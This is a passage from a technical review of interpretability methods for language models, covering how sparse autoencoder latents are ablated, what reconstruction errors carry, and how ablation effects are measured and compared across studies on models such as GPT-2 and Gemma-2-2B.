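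Donor inputs have the same limitation. If the donor for "The Eiffel Tower is in" is "The Colosseum is in", a latent that fires on landmarks hardly changes because its value is similar on both, while a latent for Paris loses its activation. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of donor affected which heads patching identified on the task with the two names. The prompts mention one person twice and the recipient once. When they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, patching missed most of the three heads that copy the answer. When they changed the recipient's name and the first mention of the repeated name, almost every variant of the method found all three.

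A good donor leaves most of the sentence intact, so the replacement value is less likely to conflict with its context. Li and Janson call this *counterfactual ablation* and consider it possibly the best of the earlier methods for isolating the effect of deletion. However, someone has to design a donor for each task, and broad behaviors may not have a suitable one. The donor also shares features with the original input, so its value can carry information that the ablation was meant to remove.

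Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the choice of donor to test an explanation. The researcher first states which properties of the input a component is supposed to track, then picks donors that match the original input on those properties but can differ in everything else. If the explanation is right, the replacement should leave performance intact. For example, to test the claim that a latent matters only as a detector of Arabic script, one would swap its values among Arabic tokens and, separately, among non-Arabic tokens. Support-preserving resampling resembles a crude version of this, for the explanation that all that matters is whether the latent fires.

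### An induction latent that one head seemed to drive

In one experiment, whether there was any result depended on whether the latent was replaced with zero or its mean. An independent researcher trained a TopK dictionary with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and looked for latents involved in *induction*, in which the model continues a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". The researcher scored each latent by how much higher its value was on 2,000 such sequences than on matched controls. The highest-scoring latent fires when a word or phrase appears a second time, such as the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break."

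To find what drives this latent, the researcher ablated the attention heads of layer 12 one at a time, without ablating the latent itself, and recorded the change in the latent's value.

| Head | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 appears to drive the latent under zero ablation, but mean-ablating any of the heads does not lower the latent's activation. The researcher concluded that the apparent circuit was an artifact of setting the head's output to zero, a value that had never occurred in the model.

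That conclusion goes a little too far. The researcher computed the mean over the induction sequences themselves, so mean ablation leaves in place anything head 3 writes on all of them. Head 3 may supply a steady contribution that the latent needs in order to fire, in which case zero ablation is detecting a real dependence, or zero may be an abnormal output for the head. A mean over ordinary text, or a donor without the repetition, could distinguish these explanations, but the researcher tried neither. Zero and mean ablation did agree for head 6, where both reduced a second latent, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30%. The experiment covers one model and one layer, and its effect sizes come from one training run.

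### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson's solution to spoofing is to choose the constant by optimisation. Let M(x) be the model's prediction on input x, and M(x, a) its prediction with the component's value set to a. The *optimal ablation* constant is

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where the average E runs over the task's inputs and L measures how far the altered prediction lies from the original one. In practice, they start from the task mean and improve it by gradient descent.

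No total ablation can do less damage than replacing the latent's value with a*. By definition, a* has the lowest expected loss of any constant. The expected loss of a random replacement that is independent of the input is an average over the constants it draws, so it can't be lower than the loss for a*. Since every total method deletes the same information, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of a* to spoofing.

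Spoofing is large by this measure. When the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small were ablated one at a time on the task with the two names, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 18% under resampling and 33% under mean ablation. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

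These figures shouldn't carry over directly to single latents. If the loss grows with the square of the edit, the best constant for the rare latent is its mean, 0.1. If the loss grows in proportion to the edit's size, the best constant is the median, 0. Either way, replacing the latent with the best constant is practically the same as zero ablation. The methods can differ much more for a latent that is nearly always active.

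Like the task mean, optimal ablation misses the contribution of a latent that is constant across the task. If the latent has the value 8 on every input, the optimal constant leaves the predictions unchanged and the measured importance is zero. Because the method picks the constant that does the least damage, it measures how well the model could perform without the latent's information. To find what the latent's actual value contributes to a particular prediction, a researcher needs a different baseline, such as zero or the value from a chosen donor.

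### A common scale for replacement values

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose to place all these methods on one axis. They start from a pair of prompts that differ in a single respect, for instance a true statement and a false one. Let a be the component's value on the prompt under study, a′ its value on the partner prompt, and m = (a + a′)/2 the midpoint. Replacing a with any value v gives the dose

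λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Leaving the value unchanged gives +1. Replacing it with the midpoint gives 0, where the value no longer favours either class, and replacing it with the partner's value gives −1, which fully inverts the signal.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on neurons and other directions in the weights of four models. They didn't test it on dictionary latents, but the formula works for latents too. For example, a latent might have the value 10 on true statements and 0 on false ones.

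| Replacement | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | +1 |
| Mean over equal numbers of both (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over general text (0.1) | −0.98 | +0.98 |
| Value from the other class | −1 | −1 |
| Value from the same class | +1 | +1 |

Zero ablation therefore doesn't neutralise this latent. On a true statement, it gives the latent the value it has on a false one, and on a false statement it changes nothing. More generally, the dose of zero ablation has size (a + a′)/|a′ − a|, which is at least 1 whenever the two values differ, because latent values are never negative. For a latent with the values 10 and 8, zero ablation gives a dose of −9 on the first prompt and +9 on the second, far outside the range between the two natural values.

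Mean ablation over a balanced set is neutral on average, but not for each pair. When a pair's two values are close together, even a small distance between the mean and their midpoint becomes a large dose, and Ahmad and colleagues found doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. Resampling from a balanced set of donors is equally likely to pick a donor of the same class, which changes little, or one of the opposite class, which inverts the signal. An average over many draws can therefore look like a mild ablation even though hardly any single draw was one.

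The dose matters because later components respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues found that many of these responses were close to proportional for doses between −1 and +1, including some that look like compensation for a removal. The responses levelled off beyond full inversion. Two studies that zero the same component on different prompts may therefore measure different parts of the response curve.

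The evidence comes from one True/False task, measured at a single answer token. The scale also requires a matched pair, and the dose is undefined when a = a′, as it is for a latent that is constant across the task. With more than two classes, the dose depends on which later component reads the signal. Much of the text on which a latent fires has no natural partner. For that text, the experimenter can still report the edit itself, (r − z)d, and the reference set or donor that supplied r.

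## What the reconstruction error carries

Besides choosing a value to replace the latent's own, the experimenter must decide whether to keep the reconstruction error. Experiments since 2024 show that this choice matters, because language models perform much worse without the error and some of its content is directly relevant to the task. Researchers still disagree about what that content is.

### The cost of leaving the error out

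Gao and colleagues spliced the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 without the error term. The loss rose to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Expressing the damage as lost compute is less misleading than the share of the loss recovered, which many papers report. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 12.0 with the whole activation zeroed, and 2.5 for the spliced model. The dictionary recovers 95% of the loss, but the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token falls from 13.5% to 8.2%.

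A large loss doesn't prove that the error holds information, because subtracting any vector of the same length from the activation would do some damage. The test therefore needs a comparison vector of that length.

### A random error of the same size

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, ran this comparison on GPT-2 small, using residual stream dictionaries with 32 latents per dimension. For each activation x, he measured the distance to its reconstruction and picked a random point at the same distance from x. He then replaced x with either the reconstruction or the random point at every token, one layer at a time, and computed the KL divergence from the original predictions over 2 million tokens.

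The reconstruction gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random point, depending on the layer, and raised the loss two to four times as much. For dictionaries trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap for attention outputs, because replacing the residual stream replaces the outputs of all earlier layers.

He also checked two simple explanations for the damage. The first was that reconstructions tend to be shorter than the activations they approximate, so he shrank x to the length of its reconstruction without changing its direction. The KL divergence was almost zero, so the damage comes from the direction of the error. The second was that errors at neighbouring tokens point the same way and add up, while random ones cancel. When he replaced the activation at a single token, the reconstruction still damaged the prediction there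 more than twice as much as the random point did.

The gap in damage between a reconstruction and a random point varied widely from token to token. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random point, and many others did far more. Token frequency did not predict which tokens had a large gap, but tokens with a large gap at one layer often had one at other layers.

Gurnee listed several possible causes. Some properties may be too dense for a sparse dictionary. GPT-2's position information, for example, occupies about 20 dimensions, so representing it would take about 20 active latents on every token. Other properties may not be represented as directions, and the dictionaries may have had too little training. He also suspected that the comparison with random edits was misleading, because if later layers respond to only half the dimensions of the activation, half of a random edit's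 squared length has no effect.

This last explanation could account for ratios of 2.2 and 4.5 even if nothing is wrong with the dictionary. For small edits, the KL divergence grows with the square of the edit's length. If later layers responded equally to a fraction f of the dimensions and ignored the rest, an error lying wholly within that fraction would increase the KL divergence 1/f times as much as a random edit of the same length. The two ratios would then correspond to fractions of 45% and 22%, neither of which is implausible for a residual stream.

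A commenter on Gurnee's post found the result mildly encouraging for dictionaries, reasoning that if decoder directions match the directions that later layers read, small errors in the latent values will fall where the model is sensitive, while a random edit will be spread over many directions that barely affect it. Gurnee replied that nearly every reconstruction should then be worse than nearly every random point, which he had not found.

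Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a better comparison. They drew two random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, took the difference between them, and scaled it to the length of the reconstruction error. This edit points mostly in directions along which real activations vary. It did more damage than Gurnee's random edit, and its KL divergence was generally close to the reconstruction's. The two nearly matched at layer 6 but agreed less closely at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Later papers sometimes cite the work as having made the effect disappear, which slightly overstates these results.

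Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded where the model's output changed most steeply. This happened around step 41 when the target was a real activation or the reconstruction of one, and around step 52 when it was random. So a reconstruction affects the model mostly as an ordinary activation does, with a small systematic shift.

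With the better comparison, the damage from removing the reconstruction error is no longer puzzling, but it is still substantial. Removing the error does as much damage as moving the activation an equal distance in a direction that distinguishes real texts.

### How much of the error is predictable

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the reconstruction error e from the activation x. They fitted a matrix B to make Bx as close as possible to e on 150,000 activations, then tested it on another 97,000. Their dictionaries covered two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, with lower values for wider dictionaries and those with more active latents. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

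The error should have a linear component if the dictionary lacks a latent for some direction u, because the error then contains x's component along u, which is a linear function of x. Shrinkage would also produce one, but Engels and colleagues found that Bx had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with x, so shrinkage can't be the main cause.

In the middle layers, at a fixed number of active latents, wider dictionaries reduced the linear part of the reconstruction error but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. They suspect that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing latents.

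Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error affect the model's performance. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part.

The activation threshold is one mechanism that can produce nonlinear error. When JumpReLU sets a weak pre-activation to zero, the signal ends up in the error term. The amount in the error therefore grows with the signal up to the threshold and then drops, which no linear map can reproduce. As a result, a weak signal along dⱼ can be present even when zⱼ is zero, and ablating the latent then removes nothing.

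The second case is a false positive. Suppose a latent fires at 0.3 even though the activation has no component along its direction d. The reconstruction then contains 0.3d, and the error contains −0.3d to cancel it. Ablating the latent while keeping the error leaves −0.3d in the activation. Any change in the model's output comes from subtracting a component that the original activation did not have.

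### Removing the error from feature circuits

The experiments so far measure general damage to the next-token predictions. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reconstruction error matters for a specific task, in which the model had to choose a verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They trained dictionaries on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and treated each latent and each error term at each token as a node in a graph. They selected the nodes with the largest estimated effects as a *circuit* C and replaced all other nodes with their averages over the task.

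They scored a circuit by its *faithfulness*:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's average preference for one verb form over the other, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node replaced by its average. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

Marks and colleagues found that circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance. When they removed the residual stream error nodes, performance collapsed and did not recover at any circuit size. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did less harm. The errors in these dictionaries accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations, so a small share of the variance can matter a lot for a task.

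Marks and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing a few of the circuit's nodes and keeping everything else, including all the error terms. The model could no longer do the task. If the error terms held a complete backup of the information in those latents, the model should still have been able to do it. So in this small model, on this task, the error terms are necessary but not sufficient.

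### A test in Gemma-2-2B

In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". When the full model barely prefers the correct verb, the denominator of the faithfulness score is close to zero and the score can take extreme values, so they kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident. On those, the mean faithfulness of a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

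Next, they replaced the residual stream errors at the last token with their averages in all layers except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored selected latents to their values from the baseline run, leaving the errors ablated.

| Latents restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The top latent of layer 18, for a plural subject | no improvement |
| Top 25 latents of layer 18 | about 0.6 |
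| Top 25 latents of layers 18 and 19 | about 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Top 3 latents of each of layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

Restoring a few dozen latents in the middle-to-late layers undid nearly all the damage from removing the reconstruction errors of about two dozen layers. The exception was the last layer, where restoring latents could not offset the removal of the error.

Kutsyk and colleagues favour *cross-layer superposition* as the explanation. This is the idea behind crosscoders that a model can compute one property across several layers. Suppose layers 16, 17 and 18 each add a third of the signal for a plural subject. In layers 16 and 17 the signal is incomplete, so the dictionaries have no latent for it and it ends up in the reconstruction error. Deleting the errors there removes two of the three parts before layer 18 adds the last. Once the finished latents are restored, the missing parts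 no longer matter.

The restoration results fit this account and many others equally well. The restored values come from the undamaged run and already encode whether the answer is singular or plural, so restoring them should help after almost any earlier damage, whether the experimenter deleted a partial signal, a complete one or something else the model needed. The experiment shows that most of the damage passes through these later latents, but it does not show what the errors contained.

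When Kutsyk and colleagues patched in error terms from a prompt with the other grammatical number, the model's preference moved towards the other verb. This suggests that the errors hold relevant information, since the patched error terms are natural vectors and damage alone would not systematically favour the opposite answer. Part of the 0.13 may still arise because removing the errors produces unnatural activations from which later layers cannot compute the key latents.

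A second rival explanation is that the errors contain ordinary properties, fully formed at each layer, for which the dictionaries have no latents. Kutsyk and colleagues find this implausible because about 12 dictionaries in a row would have to miss the same properties, even though verb agreement is very common in text. But failures in different dictionaries are not independent. Gurnee found that the tokens with large gaps at one layer tended to have them at others, and Engels and colleagues found that wide dictionaries mostly struggle on the same tokens as narrow ones. The residual stream also changes only gradually from layer to layer, so dictionaries trained in the same way on such similar vectors could easily miss the same properties.

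Kutsyk and colleagues also consider whether the errors carry a partly redundant mechanism left over from earlier in training. They doubt it because removing the errors does more harm than one would expect from a secondary mechanism. Removing the errors from four consecutive layers at a time did the most damage at layers 14 to 17 and had little effect when the window started at layer 18 or later. Removing the errors of layers 11 to 18 together lowered faithfulness to about 0.3.

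A crosscoder could help distinguish cross-layer superposition from missing latents, because it would show whether the key latents already have sizeable decoder directions in the layers where the errors matter. Kutsyk and colleagues tried to train one, but many of its latents never fired and they gave up. Nobody has tested cross-layer superposition directly on this circuit. It is a plausible explanation, but missing latents seem at least as likely.

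### Keeping or dropping the error in an ablation

The main concern when ablating a single latent is that the error may also contain what the latent represents. Hua looked for information in the error at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, using statements about cities attributed to "Alice" or "Bob". Linear classifiers using only the error could identify who made a statement, whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. They initially did better on the error than on the full activation, but this advantage disappeared with a better training method. However, a classifier can find information that the model never uses. Hua found that adding the error classifier's truth direction to the activation changed the model's answers less than adding the direction from the full activation.

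Shrinkage, where the encoder underestimates a latent's value, leaves the most literal kind of copy of the latent in the reconstruction error. If the activation has a component of 10 along the latent's direction but the encoder assigns the latent a value of 9, ablation subtracts 9 and 1 remains in the error. A later neuron with a low threshold may respond to the remaining 1 almost as it did to the 10.

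Dropping the reconstruction error removes its copy of the latent's signal, but it also removes everything else in the error. Two cases show how the choice to keep or drop the error can mislead in either direction. In the first, the latent writes a signal of 2.0, the error contains 0.8 of the same signal, and a later neuron outputs the total up to a ceiling of 1. Ablating the latent lowers the neuron's output by 0.2 if the error is kept and by 1 if it is dropped. In the second, a later neuron multiplies the latent's signal of 2.0 by a second signal of 1.5, which is present only in the error. Ablating the latent lowers this neuron's output by 3.0 if the error is kept and by 0 if it is dropped. The dropped-error effects are measured against the spliced model with the latent intact, which is the correct baseline.

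| Case | Effect with the error kept | Effect with the error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Error contains a copy | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | 0 − 1 = −1.0 |
| Error contains a partner signal | 0 − 3.0 = −3.0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In the first case, keeping the error makes the latent look unimportant, although the neuron depends heavily on the signal. The figure of −0.2 is the correct effect of removing this latent from the working model, but it understates the importance of the information. In the second case, dropping the error disables the neuron, so removing the latent has no measurable effect. A model without the error term can therefore show effects that are too small as well as too large.

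Running both designs exposes the problem. This takes four runs, with and without the latent and with and without the error. In the first case, the output is 1 with both, 1 with only the latent, 0.8 with only the error and 0 with neither. Removing the latent therefore lowers the output by 0.2 when the error is present and by 1 when it is absent, which suggests that the error can substitute for the latent. If the latent matters more when the error is present, as in the second case, this suggests that the latent works together with something in the error. In a real model, unnatural activations could also produce the difference.

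### Dictionaries trained on the model's output

If removing the error does so much harm, one remedy is to train the dictionary to leave out only what the model doesn't need. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained *end-to-end* dictionaries by splicing the reconstruction into the frozen language model and minimising the KL divergence from the original predictions, along with the usual penalty on latent values. This objective doesn't require the dictionary to reproduce the activation.

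With the same number of active latents, the end-to-end dictionaries raised GPT-2 small's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary ones did. The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 that raise the loss by similar amounts. The original model's loss is 3.139.

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
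| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Braun and colleagues added the third objective because the second has a serious weakness. With only the output to match, the spliced model's later activations differed much more from the original ones than with an ordinary dictionary. The dictionary may have reached the right predictions by a route that the original model doesn't use. Penalising differences at later layers brought the activations there nearly as close as an ordinary dictionary does, and for the same increase in loss these dictionaries needed about as few active latents as the purely end-to-end ones. (The third dictionary in the table has more active latents than the second, but it also does less damage.)

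End-to-end dictionaries help most when the experimenter drops the error, because the model running on the reconstruction alone is closer to the original model than it would be with an ordinary dictionary with the same number of active latents. Keeping the error may be riskier than with ordinary dictionaries. If the activation contains the same information twice and one copy is enough to produce the right output, training does not reward an end-to-end dictionary for reconstructing the second. The second copy goes into the error, where it can mask the effect of removing the first. Individual end-to-end latents also don't have greater influence on the output. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along the directions of latents that were not firing, and at comparable sparsity the purely end-to-end latents changed the output less than ordinary ones.

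Ablating neurons instead of latents avoids the error term. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a bias, so removing a neuron leaves no unlabelled remainder that could contain a copy of the removed information. Other neurons can still contain a copy, though. In Marks and colleagues' agreement tasks, about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of the performance, and hundreds had to be removed to eliminate it. With the dictionaries, removing a few nodes was enough, even though the errors stayed in place. Copies are easier to find with neurons because each part belongs to a unit that can be removed, but removing any single neuron may have an even smaller effect.

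## Measuring the effect, and how effects are distributed

Ablating a latent at one position in GPT-2 small can change all 50,257 logits at that position and at every later one. An effect size summarises these changes from the baseline run in a single number, and two sensible summaries can rank the same latents in opposite orders.

### What each measure registers

Suppose a model reads "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", and the next word is "Mary". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with logits of 2 for "Mary", 1 for "John", 1 for "the" and 0 for "a". The table shows the effect of removing each of four latents.

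| Logit changes (Mary, John, the, a) | Logit of "Mary" | Logit difference, Mary minus John | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, −1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | +0.38 | 0.11 |
| 0, +1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | +0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0, −1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The first removal lowers every logit by 1, including that of "Mary", so the predictions don't change. The second latent might represent "a name comes next". Removing it lowers the logits of both names equally, so the logit difference stays the same. The third removal raises the logit of the wrong name and leaves that of "Mary" unchanged. The fourth only shifts probability between two wrong words, which changes the KL divergence but none of the other measures.

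A single logit suits a latent with a known target token, and a logit difference a task with two candidate answers. Accuracy, the share of prompts answered correctly, is coarser than either because an answer changes only when another token's logit becomes higher. When *From Correlation to Cause* removed up to 15 name latents from GPT-2 together, the average logit difference fell by about 10%, from 3.71 to 3.33, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%.

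The KL divergence catches every change in the predictions, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether the latent was helping. For a small edit, it grows with the square of the edit's size. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) points out that the first derivative of the KL divergence is zero at the unablated output, so a gradient-based estimate would be zero for every latent. The paper therefore runs a real ablation for each of its 100 highest-ranked latents.

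Loss effects aren't additive either. Delisle and Tan removed the 50 most important latents of a Qwen model together, which raised the loss by 5.65 nats per prediction (nats are the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). In separate tests, they removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lies along the activations' first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, and then only the rest. These partial removals raised the loss by 4.43 and 1.98 nats, which sum to about 6.4 rather than 5.65.

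The effect of an ablation can also be measured at the next layer instead of at the output. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) removes one latent from the residual stream, adds back the saved reconstruction error, runs the next layer and records how the values of that layer's latents change. This can detect effects that later layers would cancel before the output. But it misses any effect that the next layer's dictionary doesn't represent, and the paper points out that if a second latent can trigger the same later latent, it will hide the first one's influence.

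A researcher can also keep the whole list of changes for each latent and compare the lists. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* does this to decide whether latents from two dictionaries do the same thing. A pair passes if the difference between their effects is at most half as long as the first latent's effect. This test is stricter than comparing effect sizes, since two latents can change the output by the same amount in unrelated directions.

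### Which tokens enter the average

A measure gives one number per token, and the researcher then averages. Imagine 1,000 tokens of text and three latents.

- Latent A fires on 1 token, where its removal raises the loss by 2.0.
- Latent B fires on 500 tokens and its removal raises the loss by 0.02 on each.
- Latent C fires on 100 tokens. Its removal raises the loss by 1.0 on half of them and lowers it by 1.0 on the other half.

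| Average | A | B | C | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change, all tokens | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0 | B |
| Absolute change, all tokens | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.1 | C |
| Absolute change, firing tokens only | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | A |

Each latent ranks first on one measure. The average over all tokens measures how much the model's performance on this text depends on the latent, and it favours latents that fire often. The average over firing tokens measures how much the latent matters when it is present. It favours rare latents and is very noisy when a latent fires on only one token, as A does. The signed average shows whether the latent helps on balance. Latent C does not, although removing it changes the loss considerably on a tenth of the text.

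Reading a latent at only one position can miss its effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares ablation with a probe, a classifier that reads latent values at the final token of a prompt. Zero ablation had a non-negligible effect for 548 pairs of a latent and a task. In 213 of them, the latent never fired at the final token, so the effect had to come from earlier positions. Under mean ablation this group was empty, because replacing the latent's zero at the final token with its mean changes that position too.

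Averaging over random text can hide an ablation's effect in noise. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, a researcher ablated latents on hundreds of short web snippets, averaged the logit changes, and found noise but no clear signal. A reader suggested that removing a latent disturbs the logits even where the latent doesn't apply, and therefore that nearly everything in the model depends on nearly everything else.

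That inference is premature. Ablating a silent latent changes nothing when the error term is kept, so the noise must come from something else, such as snippets on which the latent fired weakly, a dropped error term, or rounding in low-precision arithmetic. Ablating a latent that is silent throughout the snippet would distinguish weak firing from the other two, because any change in the logits would then be an artifact of the setup. Weak firing would support a milder version of the reader's claim.

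### How many logits one latent moves

A latent for Arabic script should mostly move the logits of Arabic tokens. Gao and colleagues turned this expectation into a score. They ablate a latent, collect the logit changes over the vocabulary at 16 positions, subtract the median change at each position, and join the results into one vector v with N entries. The score is

(‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂)² / N

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Before the division by N, the expression gives an effective number of affected tokens.

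With four logits, the changes (4, 0, 0, 0) have ‖v‖₁ = 4 and ‖v‖₂ = 4, so the effective number is 1 and the score is 25%, the lowest possible with four entries. The changes (1, 1, 1, 1) have ‖v‖₁ = 4 and ‖v‖₂ = 2, so the effective number is 4 and the score is 100%. If the raw changes are (5, 1, 1, 1), they include a shift of 1 in every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities but would raise the score to 57%. Subtracting the median removes this shift, leaving (4, 0, 0, 0) and a score of 25%.

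Gao and colleagues computed this for dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where latents scored 10% to 14%. Ablating individual channels of the residual stream (the coordinates of the activation vector) gave about 60%, close to the 2/π (64%) expected when the changes are independent draws from a normal distribution. Latents had sparser effects in dictionaries trained with more active latents per token (k), until the trend reversed at k = 512. At that value, k approaches the stream's 768 dimensions, and latents fire so often that the dictionary is no longer usefully sparse.

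A score of 12% still corresponds to about 6,000 tokens at each position, but it can come from a moderate change in 6,000 logits or a large change in a few. Suppose 50 logits change by 5 and the other 50,207 change by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.07. The 50 tokens are 0.1% of the vocabulary, yet the score is 12%, because the small random changes make up most of ‖v‖₁. The observed range is therefore compatible with the quite focused effects one might expect from a latent with one meaning. The score also doesn't depend on the overall size of the changes, so a latent with hardly any effect can score as well as an important one.

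### One latent, different effects in different contexts

A latent always writes along the same direction, but later layers may process its removal differently in each text. Hoang and colleagues measured how much the result varies. For each latent, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed it from the spliced reconstruction, and recorded the vector of logit changes at the position being studied. They called this set of vectors an effect cloud and scored it by the average cosine similarity over all pairs. A latent whose removal always lowers "France" and raises the same rivals scores near 1. A latent that supports copying might affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so it would score near 0 even though it has the same function each time.

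If one direction did not fit, they tested for a single axis with both signs, several clusters of directions, or a subspace of a few dimensions. They applied these tests to two groups of latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK dictionaries. In a Matryoshka dictionary, smaller subsets of the latents also have to reconstruct the activation.

The first group of latents came from tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, namely copying a sequence, assigning labels, completing made-up rules and translating words. Each selected latent was active on at least 90% of the prompts in a task. Of the 239 selections, 159 fitted no category, 74 counted as diffuse, three had a single consistent direction and three occupied a low-dimensional subspace.

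The second group came from a task about which country a city is in, where 10,632 latents had at least eight usable contexts. Some low-dimensional structure appeared in 14% of them for ReLU, 36% for TopK and 30% for Matryoshka BatchTopK. A single consistent direction was still very rare, appearing in 25 latents, about one in 400.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that a latent can be interpretable and causally relevant without having a stable effect on the output. The copying example supports this well. It is less clear how strong the evidence for "diffuse" effects is, because scaling every vector to length 1 gives a tiny effect as much weight as a large one. They kept every effect vector longer than 10⁻¹², so a latent that barely influences the output would contribute vectors that are mostly numerical noise and point in all directions. Restricting the analysis to contexts with a sizeable effect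 would show how many of the effects that look diffuse really are.

They also removed the first group's latents jointly at the final prompt position, this time keeping the error term, and measured accuracy on prompts the model had answered correctly. For comparison they removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the latents fire. The TopK results were:

| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy with matched random sets |
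|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Assigning labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing made-up rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating words | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

In all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, ablating the chosen set lowered accuracy more than ablating the random sets did on average. The gap was smallest for the ReLU dictionary on copying, where removing five latents reduced it by 4.3 points, against 1.7 for the random sets. Accuracy starts at 100% by construction, so any disturbance can only lower it, and the random sets show how much of the drop to expect from disturbance alone. The result applies to each set as a whole and doesn't show that any one latent in it is necessary.

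### A survey of single-token latents

At each layer, Cho and colleagues selected latents whose decoder direction points towards one token's embedding much more than towards any other. Each of these single-token latents has a known target token, so the change in that token's logit is a natural measure of the effect of ablating it. They ran 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, zero-ablated each latent wherever it fired while keeping the error term, and averaged the change in the target token's logit over those positions. They excluded latents that fired at fewer than five positions.

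Cho and colleagues compared each single-token latent with control latents from the same dictionary whose average value when firing was within a factor of two of its own. For each layer, they tested whether ablating the single-token latents as a group lowered their tokens' logits more than ablating the controls did. The 178 of 208 layer conditions mentioned earlier passed this test after correction for the number of tests.

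The size of the drop depended on the kind of word. Removing a latent for a number or digit lowered the logit by 0.522 on average, and 58% of these latents changed it by more than 0.1. For function words such as "the", the average drop was 0.220, and 38% of the latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. For content nouns, which make up just over half of the 26,594 latents, the average drop was 0.063, and 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1.

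A single-token latent fires mostly where the model is reading its token, but the logits at that position are for the next token. The experiment therefore measures how strongly the latent promotes repeating the token just read. Since that token is seldom the right continuation, a drop in its logit doesn't imply worse predictions.

The controls may also be too weak. Cho and colleagues measured them at the same positions as the single-token latents, but a control with a similar typical value may not fire there, in which case ablating it changes nothing. The controls' median change was 0.00000 in two of the seven combinations of model and dictionary. A second comparison used controls whose directions were as close as possible to the token's embedding, and ablating the single-token latents still did significantly more damage in eight of nine layers tested. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, however,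 ablating these controls lowered the logit by 1.32, compared with 1.91 for the single-token latents, so much of the effect there comes from the direction alone.

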